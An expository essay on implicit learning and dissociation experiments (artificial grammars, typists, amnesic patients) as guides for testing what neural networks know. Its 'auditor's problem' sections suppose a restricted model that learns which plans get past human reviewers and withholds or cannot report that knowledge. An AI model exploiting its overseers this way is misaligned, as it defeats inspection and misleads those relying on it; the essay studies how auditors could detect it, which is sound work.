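# Implicit learning and dissociation experiments as models for testing what neural networks know

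## What does it mean to know something without being able to report it?

Implicit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person does but not in what they say when asked to state it. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1960s, when Arthur Reber had volunteers sort letter strings by rules they could not describe. Psychologists still dispute what such experiments prove. A similar question now arises about neural networks, the computer systems behind today's language models, because a network learns from examples and nobody writes down what it has learned.

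Typing is an everyday case. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) describes an experiment in which 100 volunteers took a short typing test and then had 80 seconds to write the letters onto a blank QWERTY keyboard. They typed 72 words a minute on average, with 94 percent accuracy, but placed only 15 letters correctly on the blank keyboard.

Skilled typists seem never to have held the QWERTY layout in a form they could write down. In *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) gave skilled typists a tutorial on the Dvorak keyboard, which puts the letters elsewhere, and then tested their recall of both layouts. The typists recalled the Dvorak layout no better than the QWERTY layout they had used for years, which is evidence against the idea that they memorised QWERTY as beginners and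 forgot it once typing became automatic.

### The auditor's problem

Some proposals for safer AI call for a system that lacks a certain kind of knowledge. One example is a domain-restricted model, which developers train on one subject and intend to contain no model of people or of itself. Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for leaving out models of people in a 2019 post. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network and people inspect the plans. If the system has learned what people approve of, it can produce a bad plan that looks good, so the inspection is no longer an independent check. They add that a good psychological model of people makes manipulation easier, and that bugs do the most damage in a system that holds information about human preferences.

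Their post is about models of people. A developer with the same worries might also want a system that has no model of itself as an AI whose output people inspect.

Training a model on a narrow task may not keep it ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even an abstract task such as puzzle solving carries some information about whoever designed the puzzles, and a transit network is built for human passengers, so someone has to check what the model knows. An auditor might ask the transit model what a tired reviewer tends to overlook in a long plan, or who will read its output, and get back nothing useful, such as a list of stations or a statement that it does not know.

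### Three explanations of a failed answer

The knowledge may be absent. In that case the restriction has worked, and the fact that a plan looks good to the reviewers is better evidence that it is good.

The knowledge may also be present but not reportable, as with the typists. According to a two-loop theory of typing, one process turns ideas into words and passes them to a second process, which turns each word into keystrokes. The first process has no access to how the keystrokes happen. Similarly, a neural network's design doesn't guarantee that information used for one kind of output is available for another. A transit model could have learned which plans get past reviewers and use that knowledge when drawing plans, yet reveal none of it when asked about reviewers.

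A system may also withhold knowledge it could state, and not necessarily to deceive. Perruchet (2008), in *Implicit Learning*, notes that volunteers leave out things they know because they answer only when they are confident, or because they think the knowledge trivial or irrelevant. Effort also matters. He compares two experiments in which volunteers pressed keys to follow a target around a screen, without being told that its movements followed a sequence. They later had to tell that sequence from new ones. Reed and Johnson (1994) found that their volunteers did no better than chance. Shanks and Johnstone (1999) repeated the procedure but paid volunteers for each correct decision, and found very high levels of recognition. Someone who had seen only the earlier result would have concluded that volunteers could not report this knowledge.

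Whether knowledge counts as unreportable or withheld therefore depends on how hard one has tried to elicit it. Calling knowledge unreportable means that it did not come out under certain questions, with certain rewards and after a certain amount of practice, and a wider search might show that it was withheld. The distinction matters less to an auditor than to a psychologist, since both kinds of knowledge can still shape a system's plans. But it matters a good deal when choosing a remedy, because better questions or incentives may bring out what a system withholds but not what it cannot state.

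### What a dissociation assumes

Separating these explanations requires more than one kind of test. A performance measure, such as typing speed, detects knowledge through its effect on behaviour, without anyone having to describe it. In a report measure, the system is asked to state what it knows, or whether it knows. A dissociation is a result in which one measure shows knowledge and another does not, or in which a change to the experiment affects one measure but not the other.

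Perception researchers draw a similar contrast between indirect and direct measures. In a typical experiment, they flash a shape for a few hundredths of a second and then cover it with a second shape. The indirect measure is how much the hidden shape speeds or slows the viewer's response to the visible one, and the direct measure is how the viewer answers questions about the hidden shape. Direct measures also include forced choices, where a viewer who claims to have seen nothing must still pick "square" or "diamond". Psychologists disagree about whether such a choice counts as a report.

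Reingold and Merikle (1988), in *Using direct and indirect measures to study perception without awareness*, set out two requirements that the direct measure must meet for the comparison to be meaningful. They wrote about awareness, but the requirements can also be applied to reportable knowledge. The measure should be exhaustive, meaning that it detects all the reportable knowledge, and exclusive, meaning that it detects nothing else.

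Exhaustiveness can fail in two ways, which Perruchet describes using two criteria from a 1994 review by Shanks and St. John. One of them, the information criterion, requires the experimenter to ask for the same information that produces the performance. Typists, for example, may rely on stored movements from key to key rather than a map of the keyboard. If so, asking them to label a blank keyboard tests knowledge that typing does not need. An auditor who asks a model about the psychology of reviewers makes the same mistake if the model has learned only which drawings pass.

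The sensitivity criterion requires that the test pick up all the relevant knowledge, including what the subject holds weakly. The typists placed 57 percent of the letters correctly when they had to fill in the whole keyboard, but 79 percent when the experimenters cued one location at a time. Their accuracy in ordinary typing was 94 percent, so cueing reduced the gap from 37 percentage points to 15 but did not close it.

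Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, show how demanding this requirement is. Write k for the amount of reportable knowledge and R(k) for the average score on the report measure. Most people would grant that more knowledge never lowers the score:

if k′ > k, then R(k′) ≥ R(k).

But to get from "the score is at chance" to "there is no reportable knowledge" one needs the strict version:

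if k′ > k, then R(k′) > R(k).

Under the weaker condition, the score could stay at chance even as k rises above zero. The strict condition requires the score to rise with every increase in k, however small, and Schmidt and Biafora compare such a measure to a barometer that never sticks. They call this assumption untenable for real tests of perception, and it is hardly safer for a questionnaire given to a language model.

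Exclusiveness fails when a subject gets the answer right by some other route. In experiments with hidden shapes, some viewers say that they "follow where their finger wants to go". The hidden shape has already led them to prepare a movement, which they notice and use to answer correctly without having seen the shape. Similarly, a language model asked whether it can tell a strong chess player from a weak one may say yes because texts about chess programs usually say that they can, so its reply is not evidence of what it has learned.

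If the report measure is not exhaustive, a researcher may claim to have found implicit knowledge that the subject could have stated all along. If it is not exclusive, the report score is too high, and the researcher is more likely to miss implicit knowledge than to claim it falsely. Schmidt and Biafora therefore treat exhaustiveness as a logical requirement of the simple dissociation, in which performance shows an effect and report shows none, and exclusiveness as merely desirable. But fixing one problem can worsen the other. Perruchet points out that recognition tests detect more knowledge than free recall, but also let an item feel familiar for reasons the person has no insight into.

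A double dissociation, in which the same change to the experiment raises the performance measure and lowers the report measure, avoids part of the difficulty. Suppose both measures depended on a single store of reportable knowledge, and neither ever fell as the store grew. If performance rises from condition A to condition B, the store must be larger in B, so report cannot be lower in B. If report is lower, the supposition is false. This argument doesn't require the measures to rise every time the store grows, or any score to be exactly zero. Vorberg and colleagues (2003) found this pattern with hidden shapes, and Schmidt and Biafora cite several other cases, but most studies have aimed for simple dissociations.

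The auditor's position is worse than the psychologist's in one respect. The psychologist usually starts from good performance and asks whether the subject can report the knowledge behind it, while the auditor starts from a failed report and wants to conclude that there is no knowledge. Even an exhaustive report measure could not support that conclusion, because it detects only reportable knowledge. The auditor also needs performance measures, and those too can miss knowledge that is there.

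### What one can observe in a network

Neural networks offer kinds of evidence that human volunteers do not. A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software generates text by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities and adding it to the end. An auditor with access to the probabilities can check whether a model gives a true statement a higher probability than a false one, without asking it to describe anything.

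The network calculates its probabilities in layers, and the numbers that an input produces at each layer are the network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from that activity. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies probes to Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players at a chosen level of skill. At two points in the network, the researchers take 1,024 numbers that summarise a board position and fit a weight to each number to predict whether a given chess concept applies. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushes many of them to zero. The researchers then change only the skill setting and compare the probe's accuracy on the same set of new positions across 11 levels. Equal accuracy at the weakest and strongest settings would suggest that the model still has the concept when it plays badly.

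A probe can also find knowledge about people in a model trained only on chess games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned to predict the next character in game records. The researchers tested whether a probe could read the players' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, from the model. Predicting White's exact rating was a poor test because many players are close in strength, and even a probe on an untrained network missed by only 215 points on average. The researchers then had the probe sort players into those below 1550 and those above 2050. The trained network gave significantly better results than the untrained one, which suggests that it had learned to estimate skill because skill helps to predict moves. This is a small-scale example of the leak that Kumar and Garrabrant expected. The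 model cannot report any such estimate because it writes only chess moves.

Models that write sentences can also fail to express what they encode. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal workings ranks answers more accurately than any function of what it expresses outwardly. In the paper's extreme case, the model knows the right answer perfectly by the internal measure but practically never produces it, even when the researchers sample its answers repeatedly. This fits "present but not reportable", at least for the questions the researchers asked.

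A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract information from a network, but not that the network uses it. One way to test for use is ablation, in which researchers disable part of the network and see which abilities suffer, much as neurologists learn from patients with brain damage. Developers can also change a model's answers through post-training, a later stage of training that may, for instance, reward helpful replies and refusals of dangerous requests. Post-training may leave much of what the model learned earlier in place, so a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

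### Access and experience

Much of the research on people is framed in terms of conscious and unconscious knowledge. The auditor asks a narrower question about access, which is whether information that guides one kind of output is also available for statements. When a model outputs "I don't know", an auditor can compare that output with the model's performance on the same subject, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model has experiences. "Report" here means only that a system produces a statement about what it knows.

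Awareness has proved hard to treat as a single quantity even in people. Schmidt and Biafora discuss a 2020 experiment by Koster and colleagues, who turned observers' detailed descriptions of hidden shapes into seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the shape seemed to rotate or expand. As the delay before the covering shape grew, observers said yes more often to some questions and less often to others, so no single answer could represent what they were aware of. Schmidt and Biafora advise their colleagues to put aside sweeping theories of consciousness and study which tasks dissociate from one another. Researchers can do this with a machine without first settling what, if anything, it feels.

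## What do people learn from strings of letters made by hidden rules?

Artificial grammar learning is the oldest laboratory test of implicit learning, a term that, according to Perruchet, Arthur Reber coined in 1967. Volunteers memorise strings of letters such as MTTVT without being told that the strings follow rules. The experimenters then reveal that there were rules and ask which new strings obey them. Most people score above chance but cannot say what the rules are. Reber concluded that they had abstracted the rules unconsciously. His critics replied that much simpler knowledge would produce the same scores, and that people could report a good deal of it if asked.

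### Reber's experiment

The rules form a finite-state grammar, which one can picture as a set of points connected by lettered arrows. To build a string, one starts at the entry point and follows the arrows, writing down each letter, until reaching a point where the string may end. Reber and Allen used the following grammar in 1978, and several later teams borrowed it. It has five letters, and the strings in these experiments were usually three to six letters long.

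| Point | Letters one may write, and where they lead | May the string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M to A; V to B | No |
| A | T back to A; V to C | No |
| B | X to D | No |
| C | R to B; T to the exit | Yes |
| D | R to E; T to A; V to C; M to the exit | Yes |
| E | R back to E; M to the exit | Yes |

The string MTVRXM is legal. It starts with M, which leads to A. T then leads back to A, V leads to C, R leads to B and X leads to D, where M ends the string. MTTVX is illegal because its first four letters lead to C, where only R or T may follow. MTRV goes wrong sooner, at its third letter, because no legal string contains the pair TR. Every neighbouring pair in MTTVX (MT, TT, TV and VX) occurs in some legal string, but VX can occur only at the beginning.

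Reber's volunteers studied legal strings before he told them that the order of the letters followed a complex set of rules. He then asked them to sort new strings, half of them legal, into legal and illegal. Dienes reports in *Artificial grammar learning* that they were about 60 to 80 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and that they found it very difficult to report the rules.

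Volunteers did, however, often mention particular pairs of letters, as Reber and his colleagues noted in the 1970s. Reber and Allen decided that this was a small part of what the volunteers knew, but they never checked what score someone would get by applying the rules the volunteers stated to the test strings.

### Pairs of letters instead of rules

In 1984 Dulany, Carlson and Dewey had volunteers mark each string as they judged it, underlining the part that made it legal or crossing out the part that made it illegal. The volunteers classified about 63 percent of the strings correctly, and the validity of the parts each person marked predicted that person's accuracy without significant error. Dulany and his colleagues concluded that people learn many rules of limited scope, some of them wrong, and that they are aware of these rules.

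The letters people cross out don't show which small rules they were using. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, imagine someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR. That person may believe that T is never allowed, that it is not allowed in fourth place, or that the pair RT is wrong.

Perruchet and Pacteau therefore tested whether knowledge of letter pairs would be enough. They had 59 psychology students study 20 legal strings for ten minutes. Another 30 studied only a list of the pairs in those strings, with each pair about as frequent, relative to the others, as it was in the strings. Nobody could work out the whole grammar from such a list.

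The students who had memorised strings classified 63 percent of the test items correctly. Those told to look for rules got 60 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and those who had seen only letter pairs got 57 percent. But 16 of the 100 test items were illegal only because of their first letter, and students could not learn which first letters were legal from a list of pairs. On the other 84 items, the students who had studied strings scored 59 percent and those who had studied pairs scored 61 percent.

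In a second experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau tested whether people learn more than which pairs of letters are legal. After studying strings, 56 students judged legal strings, strings with an illegal pair, and strings such as MTTVX, where a legal pair is in the wrong place. Each student's score was the percentage of illegal strings correctly rejected minus the percentage of legal strings wrongly rejected, so guessing would give zero. The average was about 20 for illegal pairs and 7 for misplaced ones. Students who had studied random strings scored close to zero on both. Studying strings that followed the rules had therefore taught students a little about position, mostly about the first pair in a string, and much more about which pairs occur.

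In the third experiment, 58 students studied the strings and then reported which pairs of letters they had seen. They rated all 25 possible pairs of the five letters on a scale from 1 (certain that the pair had not appeared) to 6 (certain that it had). Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then simulated how each student would classify strings by rejecting any string that contained a pair the student had not recognised. On the items from the first experiment, the simulation scored 18.9 on their scale from zero, and real students had scored 17.2. When a simulated student rejected too few strings, Perruchet and Pacteau adjusted the cut-off for "recognised". This helped the simulation match how often real students rejected strings, but it did not guarantee a match in accuracy.

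These results show why the information criterion of Shanks and St. John matters. Someone who judges strings by their letter pairs doesn't know the grammar's points and arrows. If they can't describe the grammar when an experimenter asks for it, they may still be able to report the pairs they used, which the experimenter didn't ask about. Perruchet and Pacteau said they aimed to find out what to measure before arguing about how to measure it.

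Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, concede that experiments of this kind show only that reportable knowledge of fragments would be enough to classify the strings. The experiments did not show that people judge by pairs, because a student might report pairs accurately and still classify strings by some other means.

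### How much depends on the question

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, tested the same people's knowledge in two ways. Twenty volunteers saw 20 strings that followed the hidden rules, each shown on a screen six times for five seconds, and then judged with 65 percent accuracy whether new strings followed them too. Next they explained how they had decided and described any rules they suspected, even ones they doubted. The experimenter recorded their answers and urged them to be complete.

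Dienes and colleagues themselves applied these rules to the test strings, giving half a point wherever no rule applied. The rules predicted a score of only 55 percent. Applying the rules directly improved on a 1989 experiment in which Mathews and colleagues had volunteers explain the task to other people, who then always did substantially worse. Those people might have misapplied good advice, or learned something from its example strings without using its rules.

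After the free report, volunteers took a more specific test. The experimenter showed them the first zero to five letters of a string and asked whether each of the five possible letters could come next. Volunteers answered 64 percent of these questions correctly, while six people who had never seen the strings got 50 percent. When Dienes and colleagues used the answers to predict how each volunteer would classify whole strings, the predicted score was 63 percent, close to the actual 65 percent. Volunteers even showed some knowledge of position, accepting a legal pair of letters 68 percent of the time where the grammar allowed it and 54 percent of the time where it did not.

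Free report therefore fails the sensitivity criterion, because it misses knowledge that people use when they classify strings. People hold back what they are unsure of or think irrelevant, and Dienes adds that they may have temporarily forgotten some of what they know. They can't hold back when they are asked about the next letter.

But it is unclear whether answering such a question counts as reporting. Dienes notes that a person could pick out legal pairs with either conscious or unconscious knowledge. If the next-letter test is a measure of report, it accounts for nearly all of the volunteers' performance and leaves little that is implicit. If it is a second performance measure, the gap between 65 and 55 percent remains, and implicit knowledge could explain it. Dienes and colleagues saw no way to settle this by definition and preferred to record which tasks elicit the knowledge and which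 do not.

A second experiment tested whether a change in conditions could harm one kind of knowledge and spare the other. While studying the strings, 40 of the 60 volunteers had to call out a random digit every two seconds. They scored 62 percent on classification, against 69 percent for those who studied without the extra task, and 57 percent against 66 on predicting the next letter. The extra task harmed free report as much as it harmed classification. The experiment gave no evidence that volunteers had separate stores of knowledge for judging and reporting.

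People who can't state any rule may also have learned very little. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars*, Lavrova and Scolari had 64 students retype 50 strings in the language of an imaginary alien, without telling them to memorise the strings. The students later classified 54 percent of new strings correctly, and none of them could describe a meaningful pattern. Their least confident judgements were no better than chance, so the result failed one of the confidence tests that psychologists use to identify implicit knowledge, even though the students' verbal reports alone would suggest implicit learning.

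### Did anyone learn the grammar?

Reber's best evidence that people learn abstract rules came from changing the letters. People who have studied strings of M, T, V, R and X can classify strings from the same grammar written in different letters, such as B, C, F, G and L. Memorized letter pairs cannot explain this, because knowing that MT is legal doesn't help when neither letter appears in the test.

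Lee Brooks suggested in 1978 that people remember whole strings and judge new ones by their similarity to those they remember. Perruchet and colleagues explain how this could work when the new strings use different letters. Suppose someone studies CVC and later accepts DJD. While studying, they may have formed the rule that one letter goes between two identical ones. Or they may have stored only CVC and noticed the resemblance when they saw DJD. In the second case, they make the comparison during the test, when they already know there are rules to look for, and they need not have abstracted anything while memorising.

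Some of the transfer results fit Reber's account badly. In the 1989 experiments by Mathews and colleagues, people transferred better when told to look for rules, which is odd if the abstraction is unconscious. People who had received only spoken advice, mostly about which letter pairs or triplets to choose or avoid, transferred as well as those who gave it. According to Lavrova and Scolari, later studies suggest that transfer depends on simple, visible features, such as repetitions at the start or end of a string. So people can apply something more general than letter pairs to new letters, but it may be much less than the grammar.

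Reber's other argument came from a 1977 anagram experiment with a different grammar. He and Lewis had volunteers study 15 of the strings that the grammar could generate and then unscramble the other 28. They counted how often each pair of letters appeared in the volunteers' solutions. These counts correlated at 0.72 with the pairs' frequencies in the full set of strings, but at only 0.04 with their frequencies in the strings the volunteers had studied. Reber concluded that the volunteers had acquired deep knowledge of the grammar and were not relying on the pairs they had seen.

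Perruchet and colleagues attributed much of this result to the design of the test. A person solving an anagram can use only the letters supplied, and these came from the 28 unseen strings. The letter-pair frequencies of those strings correlate at 0.95 with those of the full set and at 0.23 with those of the 15 studied strings. The supplied letters therefore biased everyone's solutions towards the full set, whatever they had learned. To check this, Perruchet and colleagues gave one group only a list of letter pairs to study, and the same pattern of correlations appeared.

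### Compared with whom?

All of these experiments need a baseline, because people who have never seen the training strings do not always score 50 percent. They have ideas about what a regular string looks like. If legal strings happen to contain more repeated letters, for instance, and people take repetition for a sign of order, they will score above 50 percent without having learned anything. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* (Rolf Reber and Perruchet, 2003) lists 16 groups of untrained volunteers whose accuracy ranged from 45 to 60 percent, with an average of 50.4.

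Reber and Perruchet argue that correcting the trained group's score by subtracting the untrained group's makes sense only if trained people keep their initial biases and add knowledge of the grammar to them. They call this the additivity assumption. Their experiments contradict it, because features such as repetition strongly influenced untrained volunteers but had little or no effect on trained ones.

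Subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's could then mislead in either direction. If both groups score 60 percent, the difference is zero, even though the trained group may have replaced a lucky bias with real knowledge. If the trained group scores 50 percent and the untrained group 40, training may have removed a misleading bias and taught nothing about the grammar. In one of their experiments, trained volunteers scored about 56 percent with both common and rare letters, but untrained volunteers scored 51 percent with common letters and 45 with rare ones. Subtraction would suggest that people learned about twice as much from the rare letters, though the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

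Dienes and Altmann (2003), in *Measuring learning using an untrained control group*, agree that the additivity assumption is usually false but argue that it isn't needed. If learning replaces old biases with new ones that fit the grammar better, trained people should still outperform untrained people. They count this advantage as learning, even if trained people have only dropped a bad habit. They think the important question is what people have learned, and that comparing which strings each group accepts is a good way to find out.

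I think Dienes and Altmann are right that a difference between the groups shows that training changed something, and Reber and Perruchet are right that its size does not measure knowledge of the grammar. Both points apply to neural networks, which also have tendencies before they see any examples of a new task. Researchers faced the same problem when they compared probes on trained and untrained chess networks.

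### Language models and artificial languages

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three artificial-language experiments for gpt-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that newer systems have since overtaken. The models learned from examples in the prompt, without changes to their weights. After each experiment, Ma and Xu asked the models about the patterns to test whether they could report what they had learned.

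Of the three experiments, the one closest to Reber's work used two finite-state grammars, one simpler than the other. The models judged 120 strings and received feedback after each. Accuracy rose with practice and was higher for the simpler grammar, as it had been for people. The models then answered seven questions about the rules and again did better on the simpler grammar, so there was no dissociation between performance and report. Ma and Xu call these questions a test of implicit knowledge, but they measure what the models can report about the rules. The models' reports can't be compared directly with people's, because people chose from a list of answers and the models had to write their own.

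Another experiment came closer to showing a dissociation. The models read passages with invented nouns, most of which took the plural ending "-ka", and then filled in the plurals of new nouns. When five of the nine nouns were regular, o3-mini used "-ka" 76 percent of the time and correctly named it as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. Gpt-4o used "-ka" 42 percent of the time but did not name it in any of its 15 runs. This is weak evidence of implicit knowledge, because "-ka" made up about three-quarters of the plurals in the examples and gpt-4o used it less often than that. The test of what the models could report also consisted of only two open questions. Finally, Ma and Xu ran gpt-4o on a setting that removes most randomness and repeated each of three orderings of the passages five times, so its 15 runs are weaker evidence than results from 15 people would be.

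The remaining experiment used sentences of two phrases, with rules about which words go together. O3-mini rejected nearly every test sentence, legal or not, but when Ma and Xu asked it to correct illegal sentences, it succeeded almost every time, using particular examples as a guide. In several runs, it explained its rejections by saying that it had no general rule and had looked for exact matches with the examples. Its judgements alone look like a failure to learn, and asking it for the rule would not have revealed the knowledge that was evident in its corrections.

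The examples stay in the prompt while a model answers, whereas Reber's volunteers had to rely on memory. A model that states a rule correctly may therefore have worked it out from the examples only when asked, after it had made its judgements. This means a correct answer is no better evidence of how the model made those judgements than a failure to answer.

An auditor who asks a transit model for its rule about reviewers faces the same difficulty as an experimenter who asks for Reber's grammar. The model may have learned that plans with certain combinations of features tend to pass, or it may match new plans to old ones that did, and either way it has no rule to state. Perruchet and Pacteau's second experiment suggests a better approach. The auditor can guess which features matter, prepare pairs of plans that differ in only one of them, and see which plan the model chooses. If the feature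 affects the choice, the auditor can then ask about something the model demonstrably uses. If it doesn't, the auditor has ruled out one guess, but the model may still have learned something about reviewers in a form nobody has thought to test.

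## What do amnesic patients show about skill without memory?

Healthy volunteers who say they cannot state a rule may know more than they report. This is less of a concern with amnesic patients, because brain damage has destroyed much of their ability to remember new facts and events. The best-known patient, H.M., lost parts of both temporal lobes in an operation for epilepsy and afterwards forgot events soon after they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. As *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* recounts, he improved over three days, although each day he neither remembered the task nor found it familiar.

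In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that amnesic patients who practised reading mirror-reversed words on three days got faster at the same rate as healthy people and still had the skill about three months later. The patients remembered much less than the healthy people about the words and the practice sessions. Cohen and Squire distinguished "knowing how" from "knowing that", and psychologists now call memory for facts and events declarative memory.

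The evidence for skill without stateable knowledge is weaker than it looks, however. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time and used them. He later forgot doing so. *Amnesia, Memory, and the Implicit/Explicit Learning Distinction* (Ritchie, 2006) examines a broader claim, made by Shanks and St. John in 1994, that results from amnesia have no bearing on whether learning can be implicit. A patient who cannot describe a practice session the next day might have been able to describe it well at the time.

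How much a patient seems to know also depends on the test. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes an attempt to teach H.M. eight rare English words, such as "quotidian". Healthy people needed 7.3 trials on average. H.M. learned none of the words in 20 trials, and the experimenters estimated that he would have needed 335. But *A complementary systems account of word learning* reports that he scored above chance on words that had entered English after his operation when other researchers gave him cues or a choice of answers.

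### Classifying strings without remembering them

Reber's letter strings allow a closer comparison because the same strings can be used to test both performance and memory. In *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (Knowlton, Ramus and Squire, 1992), 13 amnesic patients and 14 healthy controls studied strings that followed a hidden grammar. The patients classified new strings as well as the controls but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. They also classified new strings less well than the controls when the experimenters told everyone to compare each one with the studied ones. The controls could therefore use memories that the patients lacked, but these seem to have given them no advantage under the ordinary instructions.

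However, people may classify strings by familiar pairs of letters, in which case poor memory for whole strings would not show that they classify without memory. Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, therefore tested memory for "chunks" (groups of two or three letters). In their first experiment, 11 patients and 18 controls judged 32 new strings. Half of the legal strings and half of the illegal ones contained chunks common in the study list, and the rest contained rarer ones. The table gives the percentage of strings each group accepted as legal.

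| Test strings | Controls | Amnesic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, common chunks | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| Legal, rare chunks | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| Illegal, common chunks | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Illegal, rare chunks | 28.1 | 30.7 |

The amnesic patients accepted 62.5 percent of legal strings and 43.8 percent of illegal ones, compared with 63.5 and 41.5 percent for the controls. Both groups accepted illegal strings much more often when the chunks in them were common, but for legal strings the chunks made little difference. The patients seem to have relied on the same information as the controls.

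At least five months later, nine of the patients studied strings again and then judged whether particular chunks had appeared in them. They were right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for a new group of 12 controls. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people classify strings using implicit knowledge of chunks, and that conscious memory of chunks plays no part.

Converted to accuracy, the classification scores are about 59 percent for the patients and 61 percent for the controls. The patients were about as good at recognising chunks (58 percent) as at classifying strings, whereas the controls were better at recognising chunks.

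The groups were also small. A 95 percent confidence interval for the patients' classification deficit, calculated from the averages and test statistics in the paper, runs from about minus 6 to plus 9 percentage points. The data are compatible with equal performance, but also with a classification deficit almost as large as the 10-point deficit in recognition. Earlier studies from the same laboratory also found equal performance, but all 11 patients had already taken part in those studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with new patients.

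### Patients who fail in opposite ways

The grammar results are a single dissociation, in which a group is impaired on one test and apparently normal on another. One memory system could produce this pattern. Someone with a mildly sprained ankle may walk normally but be unable to run, because running puts more strain on the same ankle. Recognition may likewise put more demand on a damaged memory than classification does.

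A double dissociation, which requires a second group with the reverse pattern, rules out this explanation. Researchers found such a group using a weather forecasting game. As *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* explains, the player sees one, two or three of four tarot cards and predicts rain or sunshine. One card goes with rain 75 percent of the time, another goes with sunshine 75 percent of the time, and the other two are weaker guides, at 57 percent. Because no card is fully reliable, remembering a single trial helps little, and players improve gradually from feedback.

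Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, found that amnesic patients improved on a forecasting task from 50 percent correct to about 65 percent, at the same rate as controls. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, also tested patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain. These patients failed to learn the task but remembered the training session normally, whereas the amnesic patients learned the task but remembered very little of the session.

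Task difficulty cannot explain both halves of this result, because the amnesic patients would need to have both more and less of a single underlying ability than the Parkinson's patients. Knowlton and her colleagues concluded that the two groups had damage to separate memory systems.

However, the forecasting task may not measure implicit learning. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that both healthy older people and people with Parkinson's disease were impaired on it, and her results suggested that players rely on explicit reasoning. Amnesic patients might be able to reason this way during the task. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* notes that their performance was normal for "at least" the first 50 trials, so the claim of normal learning is best supported for the early part of the task.

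Implicit tasks also don't all depend on the same part of the brain. In 1992 Knowlton, Ramus and Squire suggested that grammar learning might involve the neostriatum, a region that Huntington's disease damages. But in *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues (1996) found that patients with the disease learned the grammar normally, though they were impaired at weather forecasting. "Implicit" seems to describe what a person cannot report, and we can infer little from it about how they learned it.

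### Why a double dissociation need not mean two systems

In 1988 John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out that the argument for two systems assumes that more of the underlying quantity helps on both tests. If it helps on one and hurts on the other, a single process can produce a double dissociation.

Learning rate could be such a quantity. Suppose a learner keeps an estimate v of how likely rain is after a certain card, and updates it after each trial:

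v ← v + α(x − v)

Here x is 1 if it rained and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The learner predicts rain whenever v is above one half. We can compare a fast learner (α = 0.5) with a slow one (α = 0.05) on a card that is followed by rain 75 percent of the time.

A single event moves the fast learner's estimate halfway to the outcome but barely changes the slow learner's, so the fast learner retains one-off events better. But it forecasts worse, because its latest experience outweighs all earlier ones together. It predicts rain after rain and sunshine after sunshine, and is right on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent of trials. After enough practice, the slow learner predicts rain almost every time and is right on about 75 percent. The slow learner therefore resembles the amnesic patients and the fast one resembles the Parkinson's patients, although the two learners differ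 only in α.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, which they called reversed association. Researchers compare at least three groups or conditions and look for two scores that rise together between some of them and move in opposite directions between others. A single quantity can't produce this pattern if each score always rises or always falls as the quantity increases. Learning rate can violate this condition. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* notes that on complex tasks a rate can be too high or too low, so a score may rise and then fall as the rate increases.

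David Plaut made a related point in 1995 by damaging a neural network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, though the network had no module for either kind of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the second set, which refined a rough first estimate of a word's meaning. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects depending on which connections were randomly chosen. Likewise, if ablating part of a current model damages one ability, that part may still serve others.

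### One memory for two tests

Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki built a single-system model of another dissociation. In 1993 Knowlton and Squire had shown people patterns of dots, all of them distortions of one underlying pattern, the prototype. Amnesic patients could classify new patterns as belonging to the category or not, but were poor at recognising patterns they had seen. Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, suggested that people do both by comparing a test pattern with stored examples. In models of this kind, similarity falls off with distance:

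similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The number c is the sensitivity of memory. When c is low, memory is blurred and different patterns seem alike. A person judges a pattern to be familiar, or to belong to the category, if its total similarity to the stored examples is high enough.

A blurred memory can be nearly useless for recognition and still good enough for classification, as some invented distances show. Suppose recognition requires telling a studied pattern, at distance 0 from its own memory, from a lookalike at distance 0.5. Classification requires telling a category member at distance 1 from an outsider at distance 4. With c = 1, the studied pattern is only 1.6 times as similar to the stored one as the lookalike is, but the category member is 20 times as similar as the outsider.

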